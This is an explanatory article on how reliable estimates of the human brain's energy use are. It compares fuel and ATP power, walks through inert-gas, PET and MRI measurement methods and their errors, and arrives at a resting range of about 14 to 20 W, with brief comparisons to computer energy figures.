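# How reliable are estimates of the brain's energy use, and what do they show about computers?

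## What a figure for the brain's energy use refers to

The human brain accounts for about 2% of an adult's body weight and about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest. It runs almost entirely on glucose, a sugar, which it burns with oxygen. Blood delivers both through about 400 miles of capillaries, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). Researchers usually express the brain's rate of energy use in watts, or joules per second. The best-known figure is 20 W, roughly the power of a small light bulb, and engineers often use it as a benchmark for chips and AI systems.

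*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the energy use of a 1,350 g brain at about 400 kilocalories a day, the usual 20 W. Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020), in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, give 9.6 W. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, estimate that the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, uses 0.2 W for computing alone. A later version of their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, lowered this to 0.1 W. They start from 17 W for the whole brain and assign about 3 W to the cell-rich tissue of the cortex, according to the summary by Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026) in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*.

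The largest of these figures is 200 times the smallest, mostly because they refer to different things. Some refer to all the energy in the fuel, and others only to the part that cells can use. Some cover the whole brain, while others cover one tissue or one activity within a tissue. Very little of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast the brain burns sugar.

### Neurons, spikes and the pump

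The brain has about 86 billion neurons, its signaling cells. A neuron collects input on branching fibers called dendrites. If enough input arrives within a short time, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, down its output fiber, the axon. The axon contacts other neurons at synapses, where an arriving spike can release a chemical transmitter that changes the receiving cell's voltage. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Many arrivals release no transmitter, and some authors count only the arrivals that release it.

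Gray matter contains the neurons' cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and short local axons. White matter consists mainly of long axons that connect distant regions, most of them insulated by a fatty layer called myelin. Both tissues also contain glial cells, which support the neurons in various ways, such as by recycling neurotransmitter.

Signaling takes energy because neurons do it by moving ions across their membranes. At rest, the inside of a neuron sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside, with sodium concentrated outside the membrane and potassium inside. According to Georgiev and colleagues, a neuron fires once its voltage rises to about −54 millivolts. Sodium channels then open, sodium rushes in, and the voltage in the axon swings to about +40 millivolts. Potassium then flows out and the voltage falls back. Because all these ions flow down their electrochemical gradients,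 the spike itself takes no energy from the cell as it happens, but the cell must then use energy to move the ions back.

The sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the neuron's membrane, restores the ion gradients behind both the spike and the resting voltage, as Weerdmeester, Schleimer and Schreiber (2025) describe in *The electrogenicity of the Na+/K+-ATPase poses challenges for computation*. For each molecule of ATP (adenosine triphosphate, which supplies cells with energy), it moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in. Sodium also enters at active synapses and leaks into resting neurons, so the pump runs constantly. It uses up to half of the ATP that neurons consume, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*.

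Authors differ on whether the energy used to maintain a neuron's resting voltage against the leak counts as signaling. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts signaling at 70% of the energy use of gray matter and 18% of that of white matter. It classes the upkeep of the resting voltage as non-signaling, at 20% in gray matter and 58% in white. Counting that upkeep as signaling, on the view that a neuron maintains its resting voltage only in order to signal, would raise the signaling shares to 90% and 76%.

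### From glucose to ATP

Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022) describe in *Synapses* how cells make ATP from glucose in stages. Glycolysis splits a glucose molecule into two molecules of pyruvate and yields 2 ATP. Mitochondria break the pyruvate down further, yielding 2 more ATP and transferring electrons to carrier molecules. The electrons then pass along a chain of proteins to oxygen. The energy they release pushes protons across a membrane, and the protons flow back through an enzyme, driving it to make about 28 ATP. In total, one glucose molecule and six oxygen molecules yield about 32 ATP. Fahimi, Amirian and colleagues (2026) note in *Carbon-to-ATP ratios across the kingdoms of life* that some protons slip back without passing through the enzyme, and their energy turns into heat.

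A figure for the brain's energy use can refer to either of two quantities. Fuel power is the rate at which the brain releases energy by burning glucose with oxygen. ATP power is the part of that power that the cells capture in ATP. The familiar 20 W is fuel power, and the 9.6 W calculated by Georgiev and colleagues is ATP power.

Burning a mole of glucose releases 2,801 kJ. Georgiev and colleagues count 32 ATP per glucose and 0.4 electronvolts of usable energy per ATP, which is 38.6 kJ per mole of ATP. That makes 1,235 kJ per mole of glucose, or 44% of the heat of combustion. For the brain's consumption they take 0.31 micromoles of glucose per gram of tissue per minute (a cerebral metabolic rate of glucose, or CMRglc, which researchers measure in living people) and a brain of 1,509 g. Then:

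- Glucose use: 0.31 × 1,509 = 468 micromoles per minute, or 7.8 micromoles per second.
- Fuel power: 7.8 micromoles per second × 2,801 kJ per mole = 21.8 W.
- ATP power: 7.8 micromoles per second × 1,235 kJ per mole = 9.6 W.

The same measurement gives 21.8 W for the energy in the glucose the brain uses and 9.6 W for the part that passes through ATP. Georgiev and colleagues call 9.6 W the power of the human brain and describe it as a modest consumption that points to highly efficient use of energy. Their claim that the cortex computes at the physical minimum for erasing a bit builds on the same accounting. But the lower figure doesn't mean that the brain uses half the usual estimate of 20 W. The blood still has to deliver 21.8 W worth of glucose, and all of that energy ends up as heat, including the 9.6 W that passes through ATP.

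Estimates of the brain's computing capacity have used different energy figures. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reports one by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that starts from 10 W of "usable" energy and one by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that starts from 20 W. This twofold difference arises before any neuroscience is considered.

The rate per gram and the brain mass both come from Herculano-Houzel (2011), *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. She took the rate from earlier literature and the mass from her own group's data, so the two were measured in different people. The mass, 1,509 g, is also fairly heavy. At the 1,400 g that Faria-Pereira and Morais give as the adult average, the same rate yields 20.3 W of fuel power, almost exactly the popular figure. Herculano-Houzel also predicts that a human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 W, based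 on average glucose use per neuron across six species. Her table implies a round 4 kilocalories per gram of glucose, somewhat more than the heat of combustion used above.

### How firm the ATP figure is

Calculating fuel power requires only the brain's glucose consumption, the heat of combustion of glucose, and a correction for incomplete oxidation. Faria-Pereira and Morais report that the resting brain takes up about 5.0 to 5.5 oxygen molecules per glucose molecule, rather than the six needed for complete burning, so 8% to 15% of the glucose is not fully oxidized. The 21.8 W figure above assumes complete burning, and the correction lowers it to between 18.6 and 20.1 W.

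Calculating ATP power requires two further numbers, and neither is settled. One is the yield, the number of ATP molecules made per molecule of glucose. Jamadar and colleagues give 30 to 32. Biochemists used to use 37 or 38, according to *An Equivocal Final Link*, a paper on heart muscle. *Glycolytic ATP production enables rapid mammalian cell growth* uses an effective yield of 24 for mammalian cells because it subtracts the loss from proton leak.

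The other number is the energy per ATP, which varies with how much ATP the cell holds relative to the products of its breakdown, ADP and phosphate. Under standard conditions it is about 30 kJ per mole, the value in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*. Living cells keep their ATP far from equilibrium, so each molecule delivers more. Wilson and Matschinsky (2021), in *Metabolic Homeostasis in Life as We Know It*, cite 14.08 kilocalories, or 58.9 kJ, per mole for rat brain. The researchers who measured it had found that only about 5% of the ADP in tissue is free, and bound ADP doesn't affect the energy per ATP. Wilson and Matschinsky think the true value in living tissue is nearer 62 kJ per mole, because magnetic resonance measurements in liver and muscle suggest that much of the phosphate is bound too.

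Here is what these choices do to the ATP power of the 1,509 g brain, with the glucose consumption held fixed and no correction for unburned glucose:

| Energy per mole of ATP | 24 ATP per glucose | 30 ATP per glucose | 32 ATP per glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kJ (standard conditions) | 5.6 W | 7.0 W | 7.5 W |
| 38.6 kJ (Georgiev and colleagues) | 7.2 W | 9.0 W | 9.6 W |
| 58.9 kJ (rat brain) | 11.0 W | 13.8 W | 14.7 W |
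| 62 kJ (Wilson and Matschinsky) | 11.6 W | 14.5 W | 15.5 W |

Replacing 0.4 electronvolts with the rat-brain value changes the result by more than 50%, while the choice between 30 and 32 ATP changes it by only 6%. The rat-brain value seems the better choice, since it is based on concentrations in actual brain tissue, and the value in the top row is unsuitable for a calculation about living cells. With the rat-brain value, ATP power is between half and two thirds of fuel power. Most published figures are lower. In the audit by Levy and Calvert, for instance, 17.0 W of glucose yields 6.2 W of ATP, because about 11% of the glucose is not burned and 8.9 W is lost as heat.

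Conventions for the energy per ATP molecule are easy to mix without noticing. Tonielli and colleagues divide the audit's 3.09 W of ATP power for cortical gray matter among 16.3 billion neurons and convert the result into molecules at the rat-brain value, which gives 1.94 billion ATP per neuron per second. But the audit's 6.2 W is only about 41% of the energy in the glucose it treats as burned, which works out to 36 to 38 kJ per mole of ATP at 30 to 32 ATP per glucose. At that value, the same power corresponds to about 3 billion molecules per neuron per second. The difference matters little for their purpose, comparing states of a simulated network with one another, but it would matter to anyone who reused the count.

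### Where the boundary runs

The remaining differences come from the system boundary, meaning the choice of which energy use to attribute to the computation. Georgiev and colleagues give 4.4 W of ATP power for the cortex alone, a little under half of their figure for the whole brain. They describe the 633 g of tissue behind the cortex figure as gray and white matter together, but Herculano-Houzel's tables exclude the white matter beneath the cortex in primates, according to a footnote, so the 4.4 W probably covers only gray matter. The 0.1 W figure for cortical computation has a much narrower boundary because it excludes the energy used to carry signals from one neuron to another.

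Researchers have to calculate the power used by a single neuron or synapse, and they do so either from the top down or from the bottom up. A top-down estimate divides measured power by a count. Georgiev and colleagues divide 9.6 W by 86 billion neurons and get 112 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) each. The total is sound, but the average per neuron includes everything the tissue does and can hide large differences between neurons. About 80% of the neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and each uses little power. For neurons in the cortex, the same division gives 271 picowatts.

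An energy budget works upward. It takes the ATP cost of each process in the cell, multiplies it by how often the process happens, and adds up the results. For a spike, the calculation in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* runs as follows:

1. Changing the voltage of a model neuron's membrane by 100 millivolts takes at least 94 million sodium ions.
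2. Sodium and potassium channels are partly open at the same time, so some of the inflow goes to waste. The paper multiplies by four to allow for this.
3. At three ions per ATP, pumping the sodium out costs 125 million ATP.
4. About three quarters of a spike's cost arises in the axon, which brings the total to 500 million ATP.

The great merit of the method is that readers can check every step, but any step can be wrong, and the errors multiply. The factor of four has not held up well. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* cites measurements in which sodium entry exceeds the theoretical minimum by only 25%. *Energetics of the brain and AI* estimates that a spike uses a billion ATP molecules. A budget also contains no check that its total matches the power a real brain uses.

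A figure for the brain's energy use can also be average or marginal. The average figure for an hour's thinking is all the energy the brain uses in that hour divided by the thinking done. The marginal figure is the extra energy that thinking takes above rest. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed cognition uses only 5% more energy than rest, so for a 20 W brain the marginal figure is about 1 W. Either figure is valid, but a comparison has to use the same kind for the brain and the computer.

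Figures for computers use different units. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Most of the arithmetic in artificial neural networks consists of this step. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent, so engineers usually count a multiply-accumulate as two floating-point operations. "Operations per watt" is short for operations per second per watt, which equals operations per joule. A chip that performs a trillion operations per watt therefore uses one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, for each operation.

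Figures in these units also depend on which steps are counted. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), while fetching the numbers from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. The hardware manages 50 trillion additions per joule if only the addition is counted, but fewer than a billion if the fetch is included.

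## Measurements of the whole brain's power

Researchers estimate a living brain's power from how fast it takes oxygen or glucose out of the blood, because no instrument measures the power directly. They convert that rate into watts using the heat that burning glucose releases. The conversion is simple arithmetic, and almost all of the error comes from measuring the uptake.

The measurement relies on the Fick principle: what an organ takes up from the blood equals what the arteries bring in minus what the veins carry away. For oxygen:

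oxygen use = blood flow × (arterial oxygen content − venous oxygen content)

Physiologists call the term in brackets the arteriovenous difference. Suppose 50 mL of blood passes through 100 g of brain each minute, and every 100 mL of blood loses 6.3 mL of oxygen on the way. The tissue then uses 3.15 mL of oxygen per minute. The same equation works for glucose.

Measuring the arteriovenous difference requires two blood samples and a chemical analysis. Blood flow is much harder to measure. The equation multiplies the difference by the flow, so a flow reading that is 10% too high makes the estimate of the brain's power 10% too high.

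### The inert-gas method

Kety and Schmidt (1948), in *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, described the first way to measure flow through the human brain in absolute units. Their subjects breathed a low dose of nitrous oxide, which dissolves in brain tissue but which the brain doesn't consume. While the tissue is still soaking up the gas, blood leaves the brain with less of it than it brought in. The faster the blood flows, the sooner the two concentrations meet. The procedure runs as follows:

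1. The researchers place one needle in an artery of the arm or leg and another in the internal jugular vein at the base of the skull, where blood leaves the brain.
2. The subject breathes 15% nitrous oxide for ten minutes. The researchers draw five pairs of blood samples and plot a curve of the gas concentration in each vessel.
3. The area between the two curves, multiplied by the flow, equals the amount of gas the brain has absorbed.
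4. After ten minutes, the method assumes, the brain and the blood leaving it are in equilibrium, so the concentration in the vein reveals the concentration in the tissue.
5. Dividing the concentration in the tissue by the area between the curves gives the flow.

In symbols, with A and V for the arterial and venous concentrations of the gas:

flow per 100 g per minute = 100 × S × V(at 10 min) ÷ ∫(A − V) dt

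S is the partition coefficient, the ratio of the gas concentration in the brain to that in the blood at equilibrium. In 34 measurements on 14 healthy young men lying at rest, Kety and Schmidt found a mean blood flow of 54 mL per 100 g of brain per minute and a mean oxygen use of 3.3 mL per 100 g per minute.

Kety and Schmidt tested their assumptions one by one. An earlier version of the method used 1.3 for S, a value from monkey experiments with a timing error. New measurements put S very close to 1, so the old value had inflated estimates of blood flow by about 30%. Critics argued that one jugular vein drains mainly the cortex and the other mainly deeper structures. Kety and Schmidt sampled both veins at once in ten patients and found that the two sides differed by little more than repeated measurements from the same side. To check for blood from outside the brain, they injected dye into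 the artery that feeds the face and scalp in eight patients. An average of 2.6% of the jugular blood, and at most 6.5%, came from that artery.

Kety and Schmidt also compared the nitrous oxide method with a flowmeter in monkeys. Over nine paired readings, the nitrous oxide method averaged 39 mL and the flowmeter 42 mL, though single pairs differed by up to 9 mL. They called the agreement excellent, which is fair for the averages but overstates how closely individual readings matched.

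Kety and Schmidt's assumption that has held up worst is that the brain and its venous blood reach equilibrium after ten minutes, which they based on experiments in dogs. Madsen, Holm and colleagues (1993), in *Average blood flow and oxygen uptake in the human brain*, argued that this doesn't happen, so the method overestimates flow. They made 57 measurements in young adults, confirmed with brain-wave recordings that the subjects were awake, and used a computer model to estimate the size of the error. The correction lowers the classic values of 54 mL of blood and 3.5 mL of oxygen by roughly 15%, to about 46 mL and 3.0 mL. Kety and Schmidt had noticed that the calculated flow was usually still drifting downward at ten minutes. They attributed the drift to blood from outside the brain, but incomplete equilibrium would produce the same drift.

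### From oxygen and glucose to watts

The standard rates come from a 1960 handbook chapter by the physiologist Louis Sokoloff. *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, quotes his oxygen rate of 3.5 mL per 100 g per minute, or 49 mL per minute for a 1,400 g brain. A second entry, *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain*, gives the rates as 156 micromoles of oxygen and 31 micromoles of glucose per 100 g per minute. Georgiev and colleagues used the same glucose rate, which gives 20.3 W for a 1,400 g brain.

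The oxygen rate gives a lower estimate of the brain's power. Burning a mole of glucose takes six moles of oxygen, so it releases 467 kJ per mole of oxygen. At 156 micromoles per 100 g per minute, a 1,400 g brain uses 2,184 micromoles of oxygen per minute, or 36.4 per second, which corresponds to 17.0 W.

We can safely use glucose's heat of combustion to convert the brain's oxygen use into power because the brain at rest burns almost only glucose. Kety and Schmidt found that it gives off 0.99 molecules of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it uses, close to the ratio of 1 for burning pure carbohydrate.

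The two results differ by 3.3 W because the brain doesn't fully oxidize all the glucose it takes up. At Sokoloff's rates, about 16% of the glucose isn't fully oxidized. Some leaves the brain as lactate, but this explains only part of the difference. According to Faria-Pereira and Morais, counting lactate raises the ratio of oxygen to fuel only to about 5.6. *Quantitative positron emission tomography reveals regional differences in aerobic glycolysis* (Blazey, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) lists other possible uses of the glucose, such as making the raw materials for myelin and synapses. How much goes to each use is uncertain.

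The glucose that the brain takes from the blood supplies energy at a rate of 20.3 W, and the brain releases 17.0 W by burning glucose with oxygen. Only the 17.0 W figure is fuel power in the strict sense, because the energy in lactate that leaves with the blood isn't released in the brain.

The ratio of oxygen to glucose use is more reliable than either rate. Both rates are calculated by multiplying by the same blood flow, so an error in the flow cancels out of the ratio, but it still affects the estimates of power. If Sokoloff's rates need the same correction that Madsen and colleagues applied to the classic values, the estimates fall from 17.0 W to 14.6 W and from 20.3 W to 17.4 W.

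Units also need checking. Takahashi (2020), in *Metabolic compartmentalization between astroglia and neurons*, gives the rates of 31 and 156 in picomoles instead of micromoles, which would mean that the brain runs on 20 millionths of a watt.

### The 100-watt shortcut

Popular accounts usually reach 20 W another way, by taking the body's power as 100 W and the brain's share as a fifth. *Power of a Human Brain* (Ling, 2001), a web page that collects published values, quotes five books and articles. Four of them give the brain's share of the body's energy or oxygen as about 20%, and one gives the body's power as about 100 W. None of the quotations gives 20 W for the brain. The page multiplies the two numbers and enters 20 W beside all five.

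The brain's 20% share of the body's resting metabolism is mostly not an independent check on the laboratory measurements, because it relies on them for the brain's oxygen use. BioNumbers' *Percent of resting metabolism that is attributed to brain* traces the share to reviews that include one by Kety from 1957 and Sokoloff's chapter of 1960. Dividing the inert-gas result for the brain, 49 mL of oxygen per minute, by the 250 mL that Faria-Pereira and Morais give for the whole resting body yields 19.6%.

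The shortcut also mixes figures for a resting body with figures for an active one. At the same heat per mole of oxygen, a body using 250 mL of oxygen per minute produces about 87 W, and 19.6% of that is 17 W. Rounding the body's power up to 100 W raises the brain's to 20 W. Ling's page also starts from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, which is 116 W, and gets 23.3 W. But a day's food also supplies energy for walking and digestion, and the 20% share applies only to a body at rest. The shortcut and the glucose calculation agree on 20 W partly by accident, because the shortcut rounds up the body's power and the glucose calculation includes glucose that the brain doesn't burn.

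### Oxygen-15 PET

Positron emission tomography (PET) needs no needle in the jugular vein and shows each region of the brain separately. The subject receives a substance containing a radioactive atom. When the atom decays, it emits a positron. The positron and an electron annihilate each other, producing two photons that travel in opposite directions. A ring of detectors around the head registers the pairs of photons, and software reconstructs where they came from.

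To measure blood flow, researchers inject water labeled with oxygen-15 and track its radioactivity in the brain and in blood from an artery. Gjedde and Wong (2022) explain in *Four decades of mapping and quantifying neuroreceptors at work in vivo* that researchers usually model the brain as a single well-stirred space and look for the flow that best reproduces the curve in the scan. To measure oxygen use, researchers have the subject inhale oxygen gas with the same label. Brain cells turn the oxygen into water, so labeled water builds up wherever tissue uses oxygen.

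The scanner detects both labeled oxygen still in the blood and labeled water in the tissue, so researchers need extra scans to separate the two signals. *A non-invasive, reference region-based method for quantification of cerebral blood flow* uses three labeled gases: carbon dioxide for flow, carbon monoxide (which binds to hemoglobin) for blood volume, and oxygen itself. The scans give the oxygen extraction fraction, the share of arriving oxygen that the tissue removes. Multiplying this fraction by blood flow and the oxygen content of arterial blood gives oxygen use. This calculation is a form of the Fick equation, and errors in flow affect it just as much.

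Labeled water doesn't pass freely from blood into brain, so it underestimates blood flow. *Positron emission tomographic measurement of cerebral blood flow* compared water with labeled butanol, an alcohol that crosses more easily, in the same 17 people. Water gave a mean flow of 44.4 mL per 100 g per minute and butanol gave 53.1 mL. Only about 84% of the water left the blood in a single pass, which accounts for the whole difference.

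In 1985 the physiologist Niels Lassen argued that brain blood flow in healthy adults aged 30 to 40 is 50 mL per 100 g per minute, and that values outside 45 to 55 mL must come from systematic errors of method (recounted in Bäck, Jonasson and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of image reconstruction on cerebral blood flow*). Published values at the time ran from 35 to 75 mL. Lassen's rule makes sense only for group averages, since healthy individuals vary by more than his range allows.

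The spread in measured blood flow has persisted for forty years. Bäck and colleagues collected nineteen studies that used labeled water with full arterial sampling. Mean flows ranged from 0.30 to 0.65 mL per cubic centimeter per minute, or 29 to 62 mL per 100 g per minute at a brain density of 1.05 g per cubic centimeter. The team suspected the software that turns photon counts into images, so they processed scans of eight healthy people in twenty ways. Estimates for gray and white matter shifted, but the whole-brain figure changed by less than 3%. The spread must have another cause, perhaps the blood sampling, the scanners or the choice of subjects, all of which varied between studies.

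The study's own labeled-water average of 0.48 mL per cubic centimeter converts to 46 mL per 100 g, the same as the corrected inert-gas value. That method tends to give low values, so the match may be partly luck rather than confirmation.

### FDG-PET and the lumped constant

Another PET tracer, fluorodeoxyglucose (FDG), is used to measure glucose instead of oxygen. It is a glucose molecule altered to carry radioactive fluorine. It enters brain cells as glucose does, and the enzyme hexokinase attaches a phosphate group to it, the first step in breaking glucose down. It can't go through the next step, so it is trapped in the cell, and the scan shows how much has accumulated.

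Byrnes, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *FDG-PET imaging in mild traumatic brain injury*, give the equation that turns the scan into a rate:

glucose use = (glucose concentration in blood plasma ÷ LC) × K₁k₃ ÷ (k₂ + k₃)

K₁ describes how fast FDG passes from blood into the brain, k₂ how fast it returns, and k₃ how fast hexokinase traps it. Researchers calculate these values from repeated scans and blood samples, or take them from earlier studies. LC, the lumped constant, is the rate at which the brain takes up and traps FDG divided by the rate for glucose. It corrects for differences in how fast the two molecules enter the brain and react with hexokinase. Researchers seldom measure LC in the person they are scanning and usually use a published value.

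Byrnes and colleagues report human values of the lumped constant from 0.42 to 0.81. The equation divides by this constant, so the choice of value alone can change the result by a factor of 1.9. For example, a scan might yield the standard 31 micromoles of glucose per 100 g per minute with a constant of 0.65, a value they cite for healthy people. With 0.81, the same scan yields 25 micromoles, or 16 W for a 1,400 g brain. With 0.42, it yields 48 micromoles, or 31 W.

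The extremes are probably wrong, judging by comparisons of FDG results with oxygen use. *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity* reported a resting ratio of 4.1 oxygen molecules per glucose, measured with PET. That would leave about a third of the glucose unburned, twice Sokoloff's share, and the most likely cause is a wrong constant in one of the PET models. Blazey and colleagues had the opposite problem when they used a lumped constant of 0.8 to reanalyze scans of 13 men. They found a ratio of 6.5 in the cerebellum, more than the six oxygen molecules that each glucose can use, though the excess was within the margin of error. Allowing for a higher lumped constant in the cerebellum lowered the ratio to 5.7.

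Some researchers avoid the difficulty by working backward from earlier results. *Metabolic control of resting hemispheric cerebral blood flow is oxidative, not glycolytic* set the constant to 0.64 because that value made its average ratio match the 5.6 that earlier researchers had measured in blood samples. This is sensible for comparing people with one another, but the absolute glucose rate is then no longer an independent measurement. This mostly doesn't matter to doctors, because they compare one part of a brain with another and the constant largely cancels out. FDG-PET is the weakest of the four methods for estimating the brain's power in watts.

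### MRI of flow and venous oxygen

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can supply every term of the Fick equation without radioactivity or a needle in an artery. Anwar, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Cognition and brain oxygen metabolism improves after bariatric surgery-induced weight loss*, describe a version that takes about four minutes:

1. One scan measures how fast blood moves through the four arteries in the neck that feed the brain, which gives total flow.
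2. An anatomical scan gives the volume of the brain, which converts total flow into flow per 100 g.
3. Another scan measures how quickly the magnetic signal of venous blood fades. Hemoglobin without oxygen is magnetic and makes it fade faster, so the rate reveals how much oxygen is left.
4. A clip on the finger measures the oxygen saturation of arterial blood.
5. Multiplying the flow by the difference in saturation and by the amount of oxygen that blood can carry gives oxygen use.

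The last step relies on an assumption about how much oxygen blood can carry, which depends on the hematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. Anwar and colleagues assumed 0.42 for men and 0.40 for women. *Comparison of Brain Oxygen Metabolic Parameters* (Jaroszynski, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested each subject's blood with a finger prick and found values from 0.32 to 0.48. For the person at 0.32, an assumed value of 0.40 would have overstated oxygen use by 25%. Sampling is also a problem, because three of the four MRI methods the paper compared measure venous oxygen in a single large vein at the top of the head, which drains only about half of the brain.

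The four methods, applied to the same ten people on the same day, gave average rates of brain oxygen use of 118, 128, 130 and 144 micromoles per 100 g per minute. The highest average was 22% above the lowest.

Measurements differ more between laboratories than within one. Anwar and colleagues report a test-retest variation of under 4% for their technique, yet their healthy controls averaged 178 micromoles, about 50% higher than the lowest value from Jaroszynski and colleagues. The fraction of oxygen extracted was nearly identical, at 32% and 30%. Most of the discrepancy comes from blood flow, which was 67 mL per 100 g in Anwar's laboratory and 50 mL in Jaroszynski's. By Lassen's rule, the 67 mL figure is due to an error in the method.

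PET shows the same pattern. Matthew, Andreason and colleagues (1993), in *Reproducibility of resting cerebral blood flow measurements with H215O positron emission tomography*, scanned 25 people twice and got mean flows of 40.3 and 39.3 mL. The two means agree closely, but both lie outside Lassen's range. A method can have nearly the same bias each time, so a low test-retest error is little evidence that the estimate in watts is right.

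The table shows the oxygen results converted to power for a 1,400 g brain. It includes *Test-retest analysis of cerebral oxygen extraction estimates in healthy volunteers*, which combined an MRI measurement of oxygen extraction with blood flow measured earlier in the same volunteers.

| Source | Method | Blood flow (mL per 100 g per min) | Oxygen use (micromoles per 100 g per min) | Power at 1,400 g |
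|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kety and Schmidt | Nitrous oxide | 54 | 147 | 16.0 W |
| Madsen and colleagues | Inert gas, corrected | 46 | 134 | 14.6 W |
| Jaroszynski and colleagues | Four MRI methods | 50–55 | 118–144 | 12.9–15.7 W |
| *Test-retest analysis* | MRI, separate flow | 44 | 150 | 16.3 W |
| Anwar and colleagues | MRI, healthy controls | 67 | 178 | 19.4 W |

### Real differences between people

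Part of the spread in measured blood flow is real. An error in measured flow makes the power estimate wrong by the same proportion, but a real difference in flow may not change the brain's power, because the brain can extract a larger share of the oxygen when flow is lower. Jaroszynski and colleagues observed this after giving subjects 200 mg of caffeine, which narrows blood vessels. By one of their methods, flow fell from 50 to 40 mL per 100 g per minute, extraction rose from 30% to 37%, and oxygen use barely changed, from 118 to 115 micromoles per 100 g per minute. A wide range of flows among healthy people therefore doesn't prove an equally wide range of power.

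Madsen and colleagues put the variation in oxygen use between people at 11% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), and Kety and Schmidt's data give 12%. When Kety and Schmidt measured the same patients twice, the results varied by about 6%. That explains only a quarter of the variance, so most of the variation between people seems to be real.

The brain's glucose use is less clear, because two findings are hard to reconcile. Duffy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Brain glucose extraction is fixed at 10% despite twofold variability*, report that resting blood flow to the brain differs twofold among healthy people, but the brain extracts the same fraction of glucose from the blood. At equal blood sugar, someone with twice the flow would then take up twice the glucose. But *Metabolic control of resting hemispheric cerebral blood flow* found, in 23 people, that blood flow varied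 with oxygen use but not with glucose use.

All of these are rates per 100 g, so total power also depends on the brain's mass. At Sokoloff's oxygen rate, a 1,230 g brain (the weight Ling gives for Albert Einstein's) releases 14.9 W, and the 1,509 g brain in the calculation by Georgiev and colleagues releases 18.3 W. Women's brains are on average about a tenth lighter than men's, so at the same rate per gram they would use about a tenth less power. Kety and Schmidt's normal values came only from men.

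Adult age has a small effect, and studies disagree about its direction. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work from their group in which oxygen use rises by 2.6 micromoles per 100 g per minute with each decade, or about 0.3 W for a 1,400 g brain. *Human brain glucose utilization and cognitive function in relation to age* (Duara, Grady and colleagues, 1984) reported that repeated studies had not settled the question. One group had first reported lower oxygen use in the elderly and later concluded that only blood flow declines. Body weight may also matter. Anwar and colleagues found that six people with severe obesity averaged 230 micromoles per 100 g per minute, against 178 in the controls, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

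Childhood makes a much larger difference. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) combined PET and MRI data and found that the brain's glucose use peaks in childhood, at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism. The usual figure of 20% applies only to adults.

### A range for a resting adult

Lassen's range for blood flow, 45 to 55 mL per 100 g per minute, is a reasonable starting point because it includes the corrected inert-gas value and most of the MRI results. The arteriovenous oxygen difference is more reliable because it comes directly from blood samples. Kety and Schmidt measured 6.3 mL of oxygen per 100 mL of blood, and the corrected values of Madsen and colleagues imply 6.5 mL. Multiplying flow by this difference gives 2.8 to 3.6 mL of oxygen per 100 g per minute. For a 1,400 g brain, that is an average fuel power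 of 14 to 17 W.

The glucose the brain takes up contains somewhat more energy than the brain releases from it, because 8% to 16% of the glucose isn't burned. Including that share gives 15 to 20 W. Individual adults vary more widely than these averages. Their fuel power at rest ranges from about 11 to 20 W, allowing for one standard deviation of 11% either way and brains from 1,230 to 1,509 g.

The popular figure of 20 W is therefore at the top of the range for the energy in the glucose an average brain takes up. About 15 or 16 W is a better central estimate for the energy the brain releases.

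## How power changes with thinking, sleep and anesthesia

Concentrating on a problem raises the brain's power only slightly above its resting level. Hans Berger, who introduced the human EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp) in 1929, suspected that mental work adds only a little to the cortex's ongoing activity. Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues confirmed more than 50 years ago that tasks barely change the brain's energy use, as Raichle recounts in *The restless brain* (2015). In *Appraising the brain's energy budget* (2002), Raichle and Gusnard call the brain's rate of energy use "remarkably constant" across widely varying mental and physical activity.

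### The 5% figure

Jamadar and colleagues say that the brain uses about 5% more energy during goal-directed thinking than at rest. Their review takes this figure from a 2010 article by Raichle and gives it as a rise in glucose use, although Quanta Magazine presents it as the result of their analysis of PET and fMRI studies from several laboratories. (Functional MRI, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen.) Raichle wrote in 2015 that the increase is "often less than 5%", while *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* (Chen and Zhang, 2021) allows up to 10%.

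The review treats 5% as a figure for the whole brain, but most of the experiments it describes measured particular regions, where the changes can be much larger. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) reports that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when people go from darkness or closed eyes to a flickering display. Other regions become less active at the same time, so the whole brain's power rises by a smaller percentage than that of the busiest regions. An analysis of nine PET studies with 134 participants identified a set of areas, now called the default mode network, where activity falls during many demanding tasks.

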